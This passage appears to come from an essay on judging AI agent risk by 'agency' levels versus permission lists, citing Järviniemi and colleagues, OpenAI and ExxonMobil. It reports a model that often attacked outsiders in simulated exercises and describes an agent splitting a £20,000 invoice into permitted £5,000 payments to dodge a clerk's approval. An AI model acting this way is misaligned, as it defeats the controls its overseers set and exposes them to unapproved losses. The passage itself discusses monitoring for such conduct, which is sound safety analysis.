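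A plain list would have to include more than tools and time limits, though, because permissions don't show what a model tends to do with them. In Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 faced the same simulated exercises, but only Mythos 5 attacked outsiders often. If "agency" includes goal-directedness, tools and time limits are only part of what $g$ needs, so the company would have to add test results on the model's propensities. It would also have to add the model's capability scores to cover the second pair.

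Lists also tend to treat actions one at a time. In its work on long-running models, OpenAI found that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For example, if the office agent can pay up to £5,000 without a clerk, it could split a £20,000 invoice into four permitted payments. OpenAI's answer is to monitor the whole sequence and assess what outcome the model is working toward. A designer could limit total payments per supplier, but would first have to anticipate that trick.

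Thinking about agency is most useful here, because someone who sees the agent as pursuing a goal over many steps would expect it to look for ways around an obstacle and would know to check for them. Task length is a rough substitute for agency, since an agent that works for eight hours has more chances to combine small steps than one that stops after five minutes. But an agent repeating the same safe task can run for just as long as one searching for a way around a rule.

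Combining agents causes a similar problem. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier that any member has. ExxonMobil's researchers instead assess the group as a whole, because the parts of their sensor system are each at C3 but together reach C4. One part finds a gap, another diagnoses the cause and a third runs the repair, so the system can do something none of them could do alone. Accurate lists of each part's permissions would not show this combined ability.

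Agency levels may be easier for people to use than a complete list of what a system can do. ExxonMobil chose five levels partly because lawyers and risk managers take part in its reviews along with engineers. It also gives the levels informal names, from "hands on" at A1 to "mind off" at A5. A finance director might not read forty lines of software permissions, but would probably question a proposal to let a "mind off" system manage the company's bank account.
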